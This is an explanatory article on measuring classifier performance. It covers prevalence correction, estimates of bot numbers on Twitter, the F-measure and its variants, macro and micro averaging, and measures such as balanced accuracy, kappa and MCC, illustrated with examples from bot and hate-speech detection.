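Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that estimating prevalence by counting flags is circular. A low threshold flags many accounts as bots and a high one flags few, so researchers can obtain almost any number they expect. The best threshold for classifying accounts depends on how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. This objection is sound for uncorrected counts. But they also conclude that a classifier can give a reliable estimate only if the scores of bots and humans hardly overlap, which doesn't follow if researchers correct the count. A and B both make many mistakes, and their corrected counts both give 4%.

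### When the correction fails

The correction needs accurate error rates, and the rarer the category, the more accurate they must be. Suppose a researcher believes that A's false positive rate is 1.9% when it is really 2%. On the platform with 4% fakes, the corrected estimate is 4.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. On the platform with 0.1% fakes, it is 0.23%, more than twice the true share. If the researcher instead believes the rate is 2.1%, the estimate for that platform is slightly below zero.

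An estimate below zero or above 100% means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed count. Schumacher and colleagues note that researchers then have to clip the result to 0 or 100%. A clipped zero does not show that there are no bots.

The correction also breaks down when a classifier flags positives and negatives at nearly the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how uncertain the corrected estimate can be even with a good test. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because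 the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

The biggest difficulty is that error rates measured on one group of accounts may not hold for another. A change in the share of bots does not alter these rates by itself, because recall is measured only among bots and the false positive rate only among humans. The correction goes wrong when the bots or humans themselves differ from those used to measure the rates. Bot operators who learn to evade a detector lower its recall. Botometer often mistook inactive accounts for bots, so its false positive rate is higher in a group with many such accounts than in the group used to test it.

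Wu and Resnick compare this assumption with another, that the share of positives at each score stays the same. Which one is reasonable depends on whether the label shapes the content or the content determines the label. A buyer who already likes a product writes a favourable review, so the label shapes the words. But whether readers find the review helpful depends on what it contains, so the content determines that label. The Rogan-Gladen correction suits the first kind of case. It seems to suit bots too, since an account's behaviour follows from its being automated, but only while operators keep the same tactics.

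The wrong choice can produce a large error. On the example platform, 62.5% of the accounts A flags are fake, as are 0.84% of those it doesn't flag. Suppose fakes then fall to 0.1% of accounts while A's error rates stay the same. A researcher who assumed that the 62.5% and 0.84% hadn't changed would estimate a prevalence of 2.1%. Wu and Resnick found that such errors matter less when the classifier separates the classes well.

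Some methods are more elaborate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 methods on 40 data sets and found that none was best overall, although some did better on average than others when there were two classes. One of the best, Median Sweep, applies the same correction at many thresholds and takes the median result. Most of these methods still assume that positives and negatives each look the same in the new data as in the old.

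The safest course is to label some of the new data. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier to choose which cases to label, for example by taking equal numbers from every part of the score range and then weighting the results by how common each score is. The vaccine study shows why the sample must include unflagged accounts. The study counted 3.9% of its accounts as bots. If 5 in every 121 flagged accounts were bots, those bots made up about 0.16% of all accounts. But the check did not cover the 96% of accounts that were not flagged, and if 1 in 100 of those was a bot, the total would be about 1.1%.

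### How many bots were on Twitter?

The best-known estimate of bots on Twitter, 9% to 15% of active accounts, comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017). Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 90 tweets in three months. For each version of their detector, an early form of Botometer, they chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on labelled accounts and counted every account scoring above it as a bot. A version trained on older, simpler bots produced the 9%, and versions trained on newly labelled accounts produced estimates of up to 15%. The range therefore reflects the choice of training data rather than a margin of error, and it includes no correction for misclassified accounts.

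Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a recall of 89% on their labelled accounts. With these rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimated bot prevalence of zero when the detector flags 15% of accounts, and a negative estimate when it flags 9%.

Twitter could still have had bots, because the false positive rate among ordinary users was probably lower than 15%. To get their new labels, Varol and colleagues sampled equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score range, which gave too much weight to the ambiguous accounts in the middle. They didn't report the rate among ordinary users. The table shows how much the results depend on that rate, assuming a recall of 89%.

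| False positive rate | Corrected estimate if 9% flagged | Corrected estimate if 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| 8% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 15% | below zero | 0% |

Another of their results points to the same uncertainty. When they weighted one model's results to match the scores of the 14 million accounts, its accuracy was 86%, so its error rate was about as large as the share of bots they were trying to measure. They suggested that even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the human annotators. That is possible, but it accounts only for missed bots, and false positives inflate the count.

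In *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, Ferrara (2022) collected this and other published estimates, which ranged from about 9% to 21% of accounts, and put the average at 12.5%, plus or minus 2 points. Ferrara considered the estimates reliable because they were consistent and the detectors' accuracy was typically above 80% and often above 90%. Neither reason is convincing. A detector that misclassifies 10% or 20% of accounts can produce such estimates even where bots are very rare. Studies that count flags in similar ways can also share a bias, which averaging doesn't remove. Several of the studies looked only at people discussing an election or a leak, who may not resemble Twitter's users in general.

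Ferrara's survey also contains evidence that no single recall would be right for correcting these counts. In a 2018 test, an early version of Botometer flagged 99% of one group of spam bots, 8% of the bots another detector had found, and less than 3% of a group called the Bursty Bots. Suppose a tool flags 5% of accounts and has a false positive rate of 2%. The corrected prevalence is about 3% if the tool's recall is 97%, but 50% if its recall is 8%.

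The number of bots on Twitter became a commercial question in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company and then tried to withdraw. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the people it could show advertisements to. Musk argued that the real share was much higher. Varol and colleagues report that in 2014 Twitter estimated that 5% to 8.5% of its users were bots.

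The academic estimate of 9% to 15% and Twitter's 5% measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company was hiding something. The academic estimate covered automated accounts, including harmless ones, among people who tweeted about once a day or more. Twitter's covered spam and false accounts among everyone who used the service on a given day, including those who only read. Twitter also based its figure on a review of sampled accounts rather than a count of accounts flagged by a classifier. Even with identical definitions and populations, a false positive rate of 5% would have been enough to turn a true share of 4.8% into a count of 9%.

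None of this proves that Twitter was right, because its estimate depended on its reviewers' judgement and outsiders could not repeat the review. Cresci and colleagues cite the dispute as a prime example of how hard bots are to track, since nobody knows how many undetected bot networks a platform contains. To test the claim, an outside team would have needed a random sample of Twitter's daily users and a definition of "false or spam" that both sides accepted.

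## Precision, recall and the F-measure, for one category and for several

A research team that only wants to know how many bots there are can correct its count for errors. But a platform that acts on individual accounts needs to know what share of the accounts it flags are fake (precision) and what share of all fake accounts it catches (recall). Neither measure uses the true negatives, so the 96,000 genuine accounts on the example platform can't inflate them as they inflate accuracy.

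### How to make either one high

Precision doesn't count the fakes that a detector misses, so a detector that flagged only the ten most blatant fakes among the 100,000 accounts would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 0.25%. Flagging all 100,000 accounts would give a recall of 100% but a precision of 4%, because recall doesn't count the genuine users who are wrongly flagged. Nazer, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Bot Detection*, call this solution "trivial, but useless".

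Detectors A and B show the same trade-off in a milder form. A has higher recall (80% against 40%) and B has higher precision (89.3% against 62.5%), so choosing between them means deciding how much precision to give up for higher recall. The F-measure combines precision and recall in a formula that sets their relative importance.

### Where the F-measure comes from

The F-measure comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the positive class is the set of documents relevant to a query and the flagged items are the documents the system retrieves. In *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen (1979) looked for a single number to describe how badly these two sets match. The simplest version divides the number of documents that belong to only one set by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

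For Detector A, the two sets are the 4,000 fake accounts and the 5,120 flagged ones. The 800 missed fakes and the 1,920 wrongly flagged users each belong to only one set, so the mismatch is 2,720 / 9,120, or 0.30. One minus the mismatch is F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A's F1 is 0.70 and B's is 0.55.

The right-hand expression is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average would give the rule that flags everyone 52%, not far below B's 65%, whereas the harmonic mean gives it 8%.

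Van Rijsbergen also justified the harmonic mean by what searchers want. Someone who has found few of the relevant documents will give up some precision to find more, but becomes less willing to do so as recall rises. The harmonic mean fits this preference, but Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, point out that the geometric mean, the square root of precision times recall, does too, so the choice between them seems arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen had conceded that the theory does not single out one measure. The geometric mean is 0.71 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.20 for the flag-everyone rule, so it penalises a gap between precision and recall less than the harmonic mean does.

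The F-measure seems to have got its name by mistake. According to Christen and colleagues, the name dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, where someone apparently mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for this measure.

### What beta means

The general version has a parameter, β (beta), for users who care more about one measure than the other:

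Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Van Rijsbergen intended it for a user who "attaches β times as much importance to recall as precision". That description is easy to misread, and writing the formula in counts makes the weights clearer:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Each missed fake counts β² times as much as each wrongly flagged user. F2 therefore weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, and F0.5 weights it a quarter as heavily. β itself is the ratio of recall to precision at which one more point of either would raise the score equally. With F2, this happens when recall is twice precision, for example at 80% and 40%. (The book gives the ratio upside down, as precision over recall, but differentiating its formula gives recall over precision.)

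| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 62.5% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Detector B | 89.3% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

B is ahead on F0.5 and A on the other two. The ranking changes at a β of about 0.62.

The choice of β can also decide whether a change to a detector looks like an improvement. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained several classifiers on 915 threatening texts and 5,000 harmless ones, then retrained them with enough extra copies of the threatening texts to make the two classes equal in size. For BERT, an older language model, this lowered F0.5 from 0.67 to 0.46 and F1 from 0.59 to 0.55, but raised F2 from 0.53 to 0.69. These scores imply that precision fell from 74% to 41% while recall rose from 49% to 84%. That change might suit a service that sends a person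 to check on every flagged message, but might not suit one that reports the writers to the police.

*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) states that the purpose of the classifier should determine the relative importance of precision and recall. In practice, most studies use F1. Christen and colleagues found that many give no reason for using the F-measure, or only that it is common in their field.

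### The missing true negatives

Critics often object that F1 does not count true negatives. Detector A would still have an F1 of 0.70 if the platform had only 3,840 genuine accounts and A wrongly flagged half of them.

Ignoring true negatives is an advantage when evaluating search engines, because a system shouldn't score higher just because someone has added a million irrelevant documents to the collection. Christen and colleagues accept this argument for search but contrast search with cancer screening, where healthy people have a strong interest in a correct result. They conclude that the F-measure is suitable only when the negative class is of no interest. Moderation is more like cancer screening than search, since the negative class consists of people who could lose their accounts.

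The objection that F1 ignores true negatives is weaker when the detectors share a test set. The number of genuine accounts is then fixed, so each extra false positive means one fewer true negative, and F1 counts false positives. Anyone who knows the class sizes can also recover all four cells of the confusion matrix from precision and recall. Powers (2015) mentions this defence in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, along with its one exception, a detector with no true positives.

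Readers cannot work out from F1 alone how many false positives and false negatives a classifier produced. Christen and colleagues give examples with 300 positive and 700 negative cases in which very different classifiers all have an F1 of 0.769. One wrongly flags 12 negatives and misses 105 positives, while another wrongly flags 148 negatives and misses 20 positives. They advise against ever reporting F1 without precision and recall.

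### Prevalence and the always-flag rule

F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. If *p* is the prevalence, a rule that flags every account has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). No rule that uses no information about the accounts can be expected to do better, because flagging a random portion of them lowers recall and leaves precision at about *p*. The table assumes, as before, that each detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same as prevalence changes.

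| Prevalence | Always flag | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Detector A has an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced test set but 0.42 at 1% prevalence, so F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence are not comparable. B has a higher F1 than A when prevalence is below about 1.6%. At 50% prevalence, B has a lower F1 than a rule that flags everyone, even though nearly all of B's flags are correct and the rule doesn't distinguish between people.

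Powers regards this as perhaps the most serious flaw. The example that prompted the criticism came from programs that label words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb the rest of the time. A program that always answers "noun" has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their scores by replacing a principled statistical method with this kind of guess, so a better system could end up with a lower F1. Changing β doesn't help, because every weighted mean of 90% and 100% lies between them.

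Flagging every account earns a high F1 only when the positive class is common. At 4% prevalence, it scores 0.08. But researchers have often tested bot detectors on collections made up mostly of bots. In Pronbots-2019, where 92% of the accounts are bots, flagging every account scores 0.960. UnDBot scored 0.962 on the same collection, though it mistook nearly all the humans for bots.

When humans are the positive class, UnDBot's F1 drops to about 0.11, which makes its failure obvious. Accuracy is the same whichever class is positive. The choice of positive class can also change how detectors rank. With genuine accounts as the positive class, Detector B scores slightly higher than Detector A, with an F1 of 0.987 against 0.986. Making the rare class positive avoids most of these problems, but the class that is rare in a test set may not be rare on the platform.

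Powers also objects that F1 treats flags and labels interchangeably. Swapping A's 1,920 false positives and 800 false negatives would leave its F1 unchanged. That symmetry makes sense for measuring how well two annotators agree when neither is more trustworthy, but Powers finds it hardly appropriate for comparing a system under test with human judgement. Powers says the F-measure is never the best choice, although the same paper allows that it is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. That exception covers much of the ordinary use of F1 for detecting a rare category.

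### Different weights for different detectors

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* (2018), make a less obvious criticism. They show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = *w* × recall + (1 − *w*) × precision

where *w* = positive cases / (positive cases + flagged cases)

The weight depends on how many cases the classifier flags. For Detector A, *w* is 4,000 / 9,120, so recall has a weight of 44%. B flags far fewer accounts, so its recall has a weight of 69%. Hand and Christen call comparing classifiers this way "clearly nonsensical" because it uses a different measure for each one. They liken it to deciding who is taller by comparing one person's height in centimetres with another's in inches.

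The gap between A and B depends heavily on the weights. With F1, A leads by 0.15. If B's recall also had a weight of 44%, B would score 0.68 and A would lead by only 0.03. If the weight on recall were below about 40%, B would score higher than A.

Hand and Christen propose adjusting the thresholds so that all the classifiers flag the same number of cases, which gives them the same weights. As a convention, they suggest flagging as many cases as there are positives. On the example platform, each detector would flag 4,000 accounts, and its precision, recall and F1 would then be equal. This makes the comparison fair, but F1 adds little to it, because when detectors flag equally many accounts on the same test set, the one with the most true positives has the highest precision, recall, F1 and even accuracy.

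The criticism is also less damaging than the comparison with inches suggests. The harmonic mean penalizes a very low precision or recall because its weights change, and those changing weights follow from van Rijsbergen's assumption that the more recall a user already has, the less they value any extra. Someone with those preferences can use F1 consistently. The difficulty is that few people who report F1 have asked whether the platform or its users have such preferences, and Hand and Christen note that even doctors find it very hard to quantify how much worse one error is than the other.

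Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, offer a partial solution called F-star, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is the number of accounts that are both fake and flagged, divided by the number that are fake, flagged or both. A's F-star is 54% and B's is 38%. F-star is easier to explain than F1 because it is a proportion of accounts, which F1 is not. But it always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, so it doesn't help decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

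### The case for favouring recall

Nazer and colleagues argue that bot researchers have focused too much on precision or F1. Platforms want to keep their active users and avoid suspending real people, which favours precision. People who use or study a platform mainly want to encounter fewer bots, which favours recall, even if precision falls somewhat.

REFOCUS, a bot detector by Nazer and colleagues, uses an Fβ with β above 1 to choose its threshold. They tried values from 1 to 5 on three collections of Twitter accounts, and accepted a higher β only if recall rose by more than F1 fell. A β of 2 gave the best compromise on two of the collections. On the third, β made no difference because the bots and humans were easy to tell apart. On a collection of Arabic-language accounts, REFOCUS had 6% higher recall than a standard classifier and 2% lower F1. They conclude that a detector can reach high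 recall without much loss of overall performance.

That conclusion depends on measuring the loss with F1, in which higher recall offsets part of the fall in precision. Suppose a detector starts with precision and recall both at 80%. If recall rises to 86% and F1 falls by only two points, precision must have dropped to about 71%, so the share of flags that are wrong grows from 20% to 29%.

The division between platforms and users is also too simple, because the people a detector wrongly flags are users too, and they would probably prefer precision. Favouring recall makes most sense when a flag has mild consequences, such as removing an account from a research sample or showing its posts to fewer people.

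### Averaging over several categories

Many classifiers sort posts into more than two categories, such as hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Each category has its own precision, recall and F1, which researchers calculate by treating that category as positive and all the others as negative. To get a single number, they combine the results in one of three ways.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the per-category F1 scores, so every category counts equally however rare it is. Weighted F1 is the average of the same scores weighted by each category's share of the cases. *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* (2014), a study of relations between word meanings, describes this weighting as standard practice. Micro F1 applies the formula once, to the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all categories.

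When every case has exactly one true label and the classifier assigns exactly one, micro F1 equals accuracy. If a classifier labels a hateful post as merely offensive, the mistake counts as both a false positive for "offensive" and a false negative for "hate". Total false positives and total false negatives therefore both equal the number of mistakes. Micro precision and micro recall are then both correct cases / (correct cases + mistakes), which is accuracy, so their harmonic mean, micro F1, is also accuracy. The equality fails if posts can have several labels, or if the evaluator leaves one category out of the totals.

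The same averages work with two categories. The table applies them to fake and genuine accounts, and includes the trivial baseline.

| | Trivial baseline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fake accounts | 0 | 0.702 | 0.552 |
| F1, genuine accounts | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Macro F1 | 0.490 | 0.844 | 0.770 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Micro F1 (= accuracy) | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.974 |

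Weighted and micro F1 have the same problem as accuracy. A baseline program that finds no fakes has a weighted F1 of 0.94, and a reader who sees only "F1 = 0.94" might assume that it describes the fakes. Macro F1 exposes the failure much better, since the baseline scores only 0.49. But the easy class still counts for half of the average, so A has a macro F1 of 0.84 when its F1 for fakes is 0.70.

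Powers objects to any averaging of F1 scores. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class, so averages of either are still meaningful. F1 is not a share of any real group, and neither is an average of F1 scores. Christen and colleagues agree. The objection applies to averages over data sets as well as over categories.

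The method of calculating scores also affects the results of cross-validation, in which researchers divide their data into parts and use each part in turn as the test set. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* warns that this choice is particularly important when classes are imbalanced. Suppose two parts contain two fakes each, and a detector finds both fakes in the first part and neither in the second, with no false alarms. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.5, but F1 calculated from the combined counts is 0.67.

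### Two formulas for macro F1

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two different formulas called "macro F1" in published work. One calculates F1 for each category and averages the results, as in the table above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the categories, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. Switching from the first formula to the second raises Detector A's score from 0.844 to 0.847 and Detector B's from 0.770 to 0.800. The increase is larger for B because its precision and recall on fake accounts are further apart.

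One of their examples shows how far the two formulas can diverge. A classifier sorts 10,200 cases into two categories, *a* and *b*. It correctly assigns all 100 cases of *a*, but puts 10,000 of the 10,100 cases of *b* into *a*. Category *a* has perfect recall and a precision of 1%, while *b* has perfect precision and a recall of 1%. Both F1 scores are 0.02, and so is their average. But precision and recall each average just over 0.5, so the second formula gives 0.505, even though the classifier misclassifies 98% of cases.

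The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently, and the second tends to favour those that lean heavily towards one category. When Opitz and Burst simulated random guessing on data split 95% to 5%, the second formula gave scores of up to about 0.56 and the first only up to about 0.41. They recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

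### Averages that hid weak results

An average score can hide poor performance on a rare category. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, paid people to label tweets containing words from a list of hate terms. Of the 24,802 tweets in the final set, about 5% were hate speech and 76% were offensive but not hateful. Their best classifier had an overall precision of 0.91, recall of 0.90 and F1 of 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of 0.51.

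The paper doesn't name the type of average, but its overall scores must be weighted by class size. Recall on hate speech is 0.61, so a plain average over the three categories could not exceed 0.87 even if recall on the other two were perfect, and the reported overall recall is higher. Micro-averaging would have made precision and recall equal, but the reported values differ. Weighting by class size gives hate speech about a twentieth of the total weight, so the overall F1 would still have been about 0.87 if the F1 for hate speech had been zero.

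Davidson and colleagues published the weak results and examined the errors closely. They presented it as a success that the classifier labelled only 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. But offensive tweets were about 15 times as common as hateful ones, so this 5% made up more than half of the tweets the classifier labelled as hate speech. The true performance may have been even lower, because they report training the final model on the whole data set and then using it to label the same tweets.

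*Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (Davoudi, Klein and colleagues, 2019) tested bot detectors on a sample from a database of Twitter users who had announced a pregnancy. Annotators found 413 bots and 7,849 other users, so bots made up 5% of the accounts they could label. The researchers kept a fifth of these accounts for testing. They compared Botometer with two classifiers, one that used only Botometer's score and one that added features such as how often an account repeated itself or posted links.

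| | Precision, bots | Recall, bots | F1, bots | F1, non-bots | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer | 0.276 | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.945 | 0.653 |
| Classifier using Botometer's score | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.962 | 0.624 |
| Classifier with added features | 0.678 | 0.724 | 0.700 | 0.984 | 0.842 |

The best system had a macro F1 of 0.842, but its F1 for bots was only 0.700. About a third of the accounts it flagged were not bots, and it missed more than a quarter of the bots. Nearly three-quarters of the accounts Botometer flagged were not bots, yet its macro F1 of 0.653 might pass for mediocre. Labelling every account a non-bot would have given a macro F1 of about 0.49. The second formula for macro F1 would have raised Botometer's score to 0.673.

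Davoudi and colleagues rightly gave the more important figure, the 0.700 for bots, in their abstract and left the average to the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Botometer, however. The annotators counted any account that didn't seem to post personal information as a bot, including companies and support groups run by people. Of the 25 bots that the best system missed, only one automatically reposted other people's tweets. Botometer detects automation, so part of its low score comes from a different definition of "bot".

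Both studies predate the use of large language models as classifiers, but newer models haven't removed the need for per-class scores. In the 2025 study of threatening texts, Nguyen and colleagues report scores for the threatening class and stress that accuracy is not enough. One of the older methods they compared, which represents texts by the typical contexts of their words, had an accuracy of 84.6% and an F1 of 0.04. These scores imply that it found 2 of the 93 threatening texts in the test set and raised no false alarms. Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.84 on the same texts. If the researchers had published only weighted averages, the F1 reported for that older method would have been 0.78.

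## Single-number measures that use all four cells

Several measures combine all four cells of the confusion matrix, including the true negatives that F1 leaves out, without letting the common class dominate as it does in accuracy. One is balanced accuracy. The older method that found only 2 of the 93 threatening texts would have scored 0.51 on it, barely above the 0.50 that a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. The best-known others are informedness, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Since 2020, researchers have argued over whether MCC should be the standard measure.

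### Balanced accuracy and informedness

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Detector A's balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89, and Detector B's is 0.70. These are also the accuracies the detectors would have if half of all accounts were fake. A detector that fails on the smaller class can have high accuracy but low balanced accuracy. On Pronbots-2019, UnDBot mistook nearly all the humans for bots, and its accuracy was 92.7% but its balanced accuracy was only about 0.53.

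Informedness, also known as Youden's J, carries the same information on a scale where a detector that knows nothing scores 0:

J = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false positive rate

A's J is 0.78 and B's is 0.40. According to *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021), C. S. Peirce introduced the measure in 1884, and it was introduced again by Youden in 1950 and Powers in 2003. Finley's tornado forecasts had a J of 0.52, while always predicting "no tornado" would have scored 0.

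*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains the measure through betting. Suppose a gambler bets one coin on each of A's decisions at fair odds. With 1 account in 25 fake, a correct bet on "fake" returns 25 coins and a correct bet on "genuine" returns about 1.04. Over 100,000 accounts, the gambler gains 78,000 coins, or 0.78 per bet.

The geometric mean of recall and specificity, √(recall × specificity), is 0.89 for A and 0.63 for B. Neglecting one class lowers it more than it lowers balanced accuracy, and it is zero if either rate is zero. *CARE* (2026), a study of reasoning by language-model agents, reports it to reveal models that give nearly every case the same answer.

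### Kappa, MCC and P4

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they label the same cases. It subtracts the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a classifier, chance agreement is the accuracy to expect from flagging the same number of accounts at random. A flags 5,120 accounts on the example platform, and flagging that many at random would classify 91.3% of all accounts correctly. A classifies 97.3% correctly, which covers 69% of the distance from 91.3% to 100%, so its kappa is 0.69. B flags fewer accounts, which raises its chance agreement to 94.4%, and its kappa is 0.54.

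Matthews developed MCC in 1975 to compare chemical structures. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between labels and decisions, with 1 standing for "fake" and 0 for "genuine" in both:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, −1 for a detector that is always wrong, and 0 on average for random flagging. Its formula gives 0/0 for the trivial baseline, which flags nobody. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows that 0 is a sensible value to use in that case.

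P4, a newer extension of F1, is the harmonic mean of precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged accounts that are genuine). A low value for any of the four lowers P4 sharply.

The table includes the third detector from the discussion of accuracy, which has A's recall but wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts.

| | Trivial baseline | Detector A | Detector B | Third detector |
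|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Informedness (J) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| P4 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Every measure except accuracy ranks A above B and the third detector well above the baseline. But the third detector is nearly as good as A by balanced accuracy, and slightly worse than B by kappa, MCC and P4. The measures disagree because its 4,800 false positives are only 5% of genuine accounts but 60% of the accounts it flags.

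### How prevalence affects the scores

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists 11 measures that stay the same when only prevalence changes and 11 that vary. Balanced accuracy, informedness and the geometric mean stay the same because they depend only on recall and specificity. Kappa, MCC, accuracy, precision and F1 vary. P4 isn't listed, but it also varies because it includes precision.

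Chicco and colleagues derive a formula that shows how MCC depends on prevalence:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here *p* is prevalence and *q* is the share of accounts the detector flags. For A on the example platform, MCC is 0.78 × √(0.0384 / 0.0486), or 0.69. As fakes become rarer, *p* approaches zero but *q* can't fall below A's false positive rate of 2%, so the square root shrinks and MCC falls.

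| Prevalence | J, A | Kappa, A | MCC, A | J, B | Kappa, B | MCC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

At 0.1% prevalence, A's balanced accuracy is still 0.89, but its MCC is about 0.17. Both are correct, and they suit different purposes.

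A stable score helps when comparing detectors tested on different data. Chicco and colleagues imagine two publications. In one, a classifier has recall and specificity of 70% on a balanced data set, for an MCC of 0.4. In the other, a classifier reaches 80% on both, but its MCC is only 0.3 because just 5% of its cases are positive. A reader who compared the MCCs would choose the worse classifier. J ranks the two correctly, at 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The comparison is still valid only if the two data sets contain equally difficult cases.

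A score that falls as prevalence falls is more useful for deciding whether a detector is good enough for one particular platform. Balanced accuracy treats the two classes as if they were the same size, so it does not show that 96% of A's flags are wrong at 0.1% prevalence. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) calls balanced accuracy unsuitable for extremely imbalanced data because it gives the minority class too much weight. MCC falls as precision falls, and B has a higher MCC than A once prevalence drops below about 1.5%, even though A has the higher balanced accuracy at any prevalence.

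However, a classifier with a low MCC can still do much better than guessing. In another example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier finds 100 of 101 positives among 100,001 cases and wrongly flags 5,000 negatives. Its MCC is only 0.14, but its J is 0.94, and a flagged case is about 19 times as likely to be positive as a case picked at random. They illustrate the point with students who copy some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the fraction of answers copied, however many of the correct answers are "yes", while MCC can differ from that fraction.

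Fixed quality bands for MCC are misleading for the same reason. *Demystifying the trend of the healthcare index* (2026), a study of a share index, describes a model as excellent if its MCC is at least 0.7 and poor if its MCC is between 0.1 and 0.3. On that scale, A is excellent when half of the accounts are fake and poor when one in a thousand is fake.

### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that all scientific communities should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. In one of their examples, 91 of 100 people are sick, and a classifier labels all 9 healthy people sick and misses one patient. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. They also tested several classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. The classifier with the best F1 and accuracy had a recall of 92% but a specificity of 52%. The one with the best MCC had a recall of 85%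 and a specificity of 69%.

In their 2021 paper, Chicco and colleagues compare MCC with balanced accuracy and informedness, and argue that a high MCC guarantees high recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of the four, since either precision or negative predictive value may be low. They recommend MCC by default, but prefer informedness for comparisons across data sets and for measuring how far a classifier is from guessing. They also allow that F1 may be more relevant when the positive class matters more.

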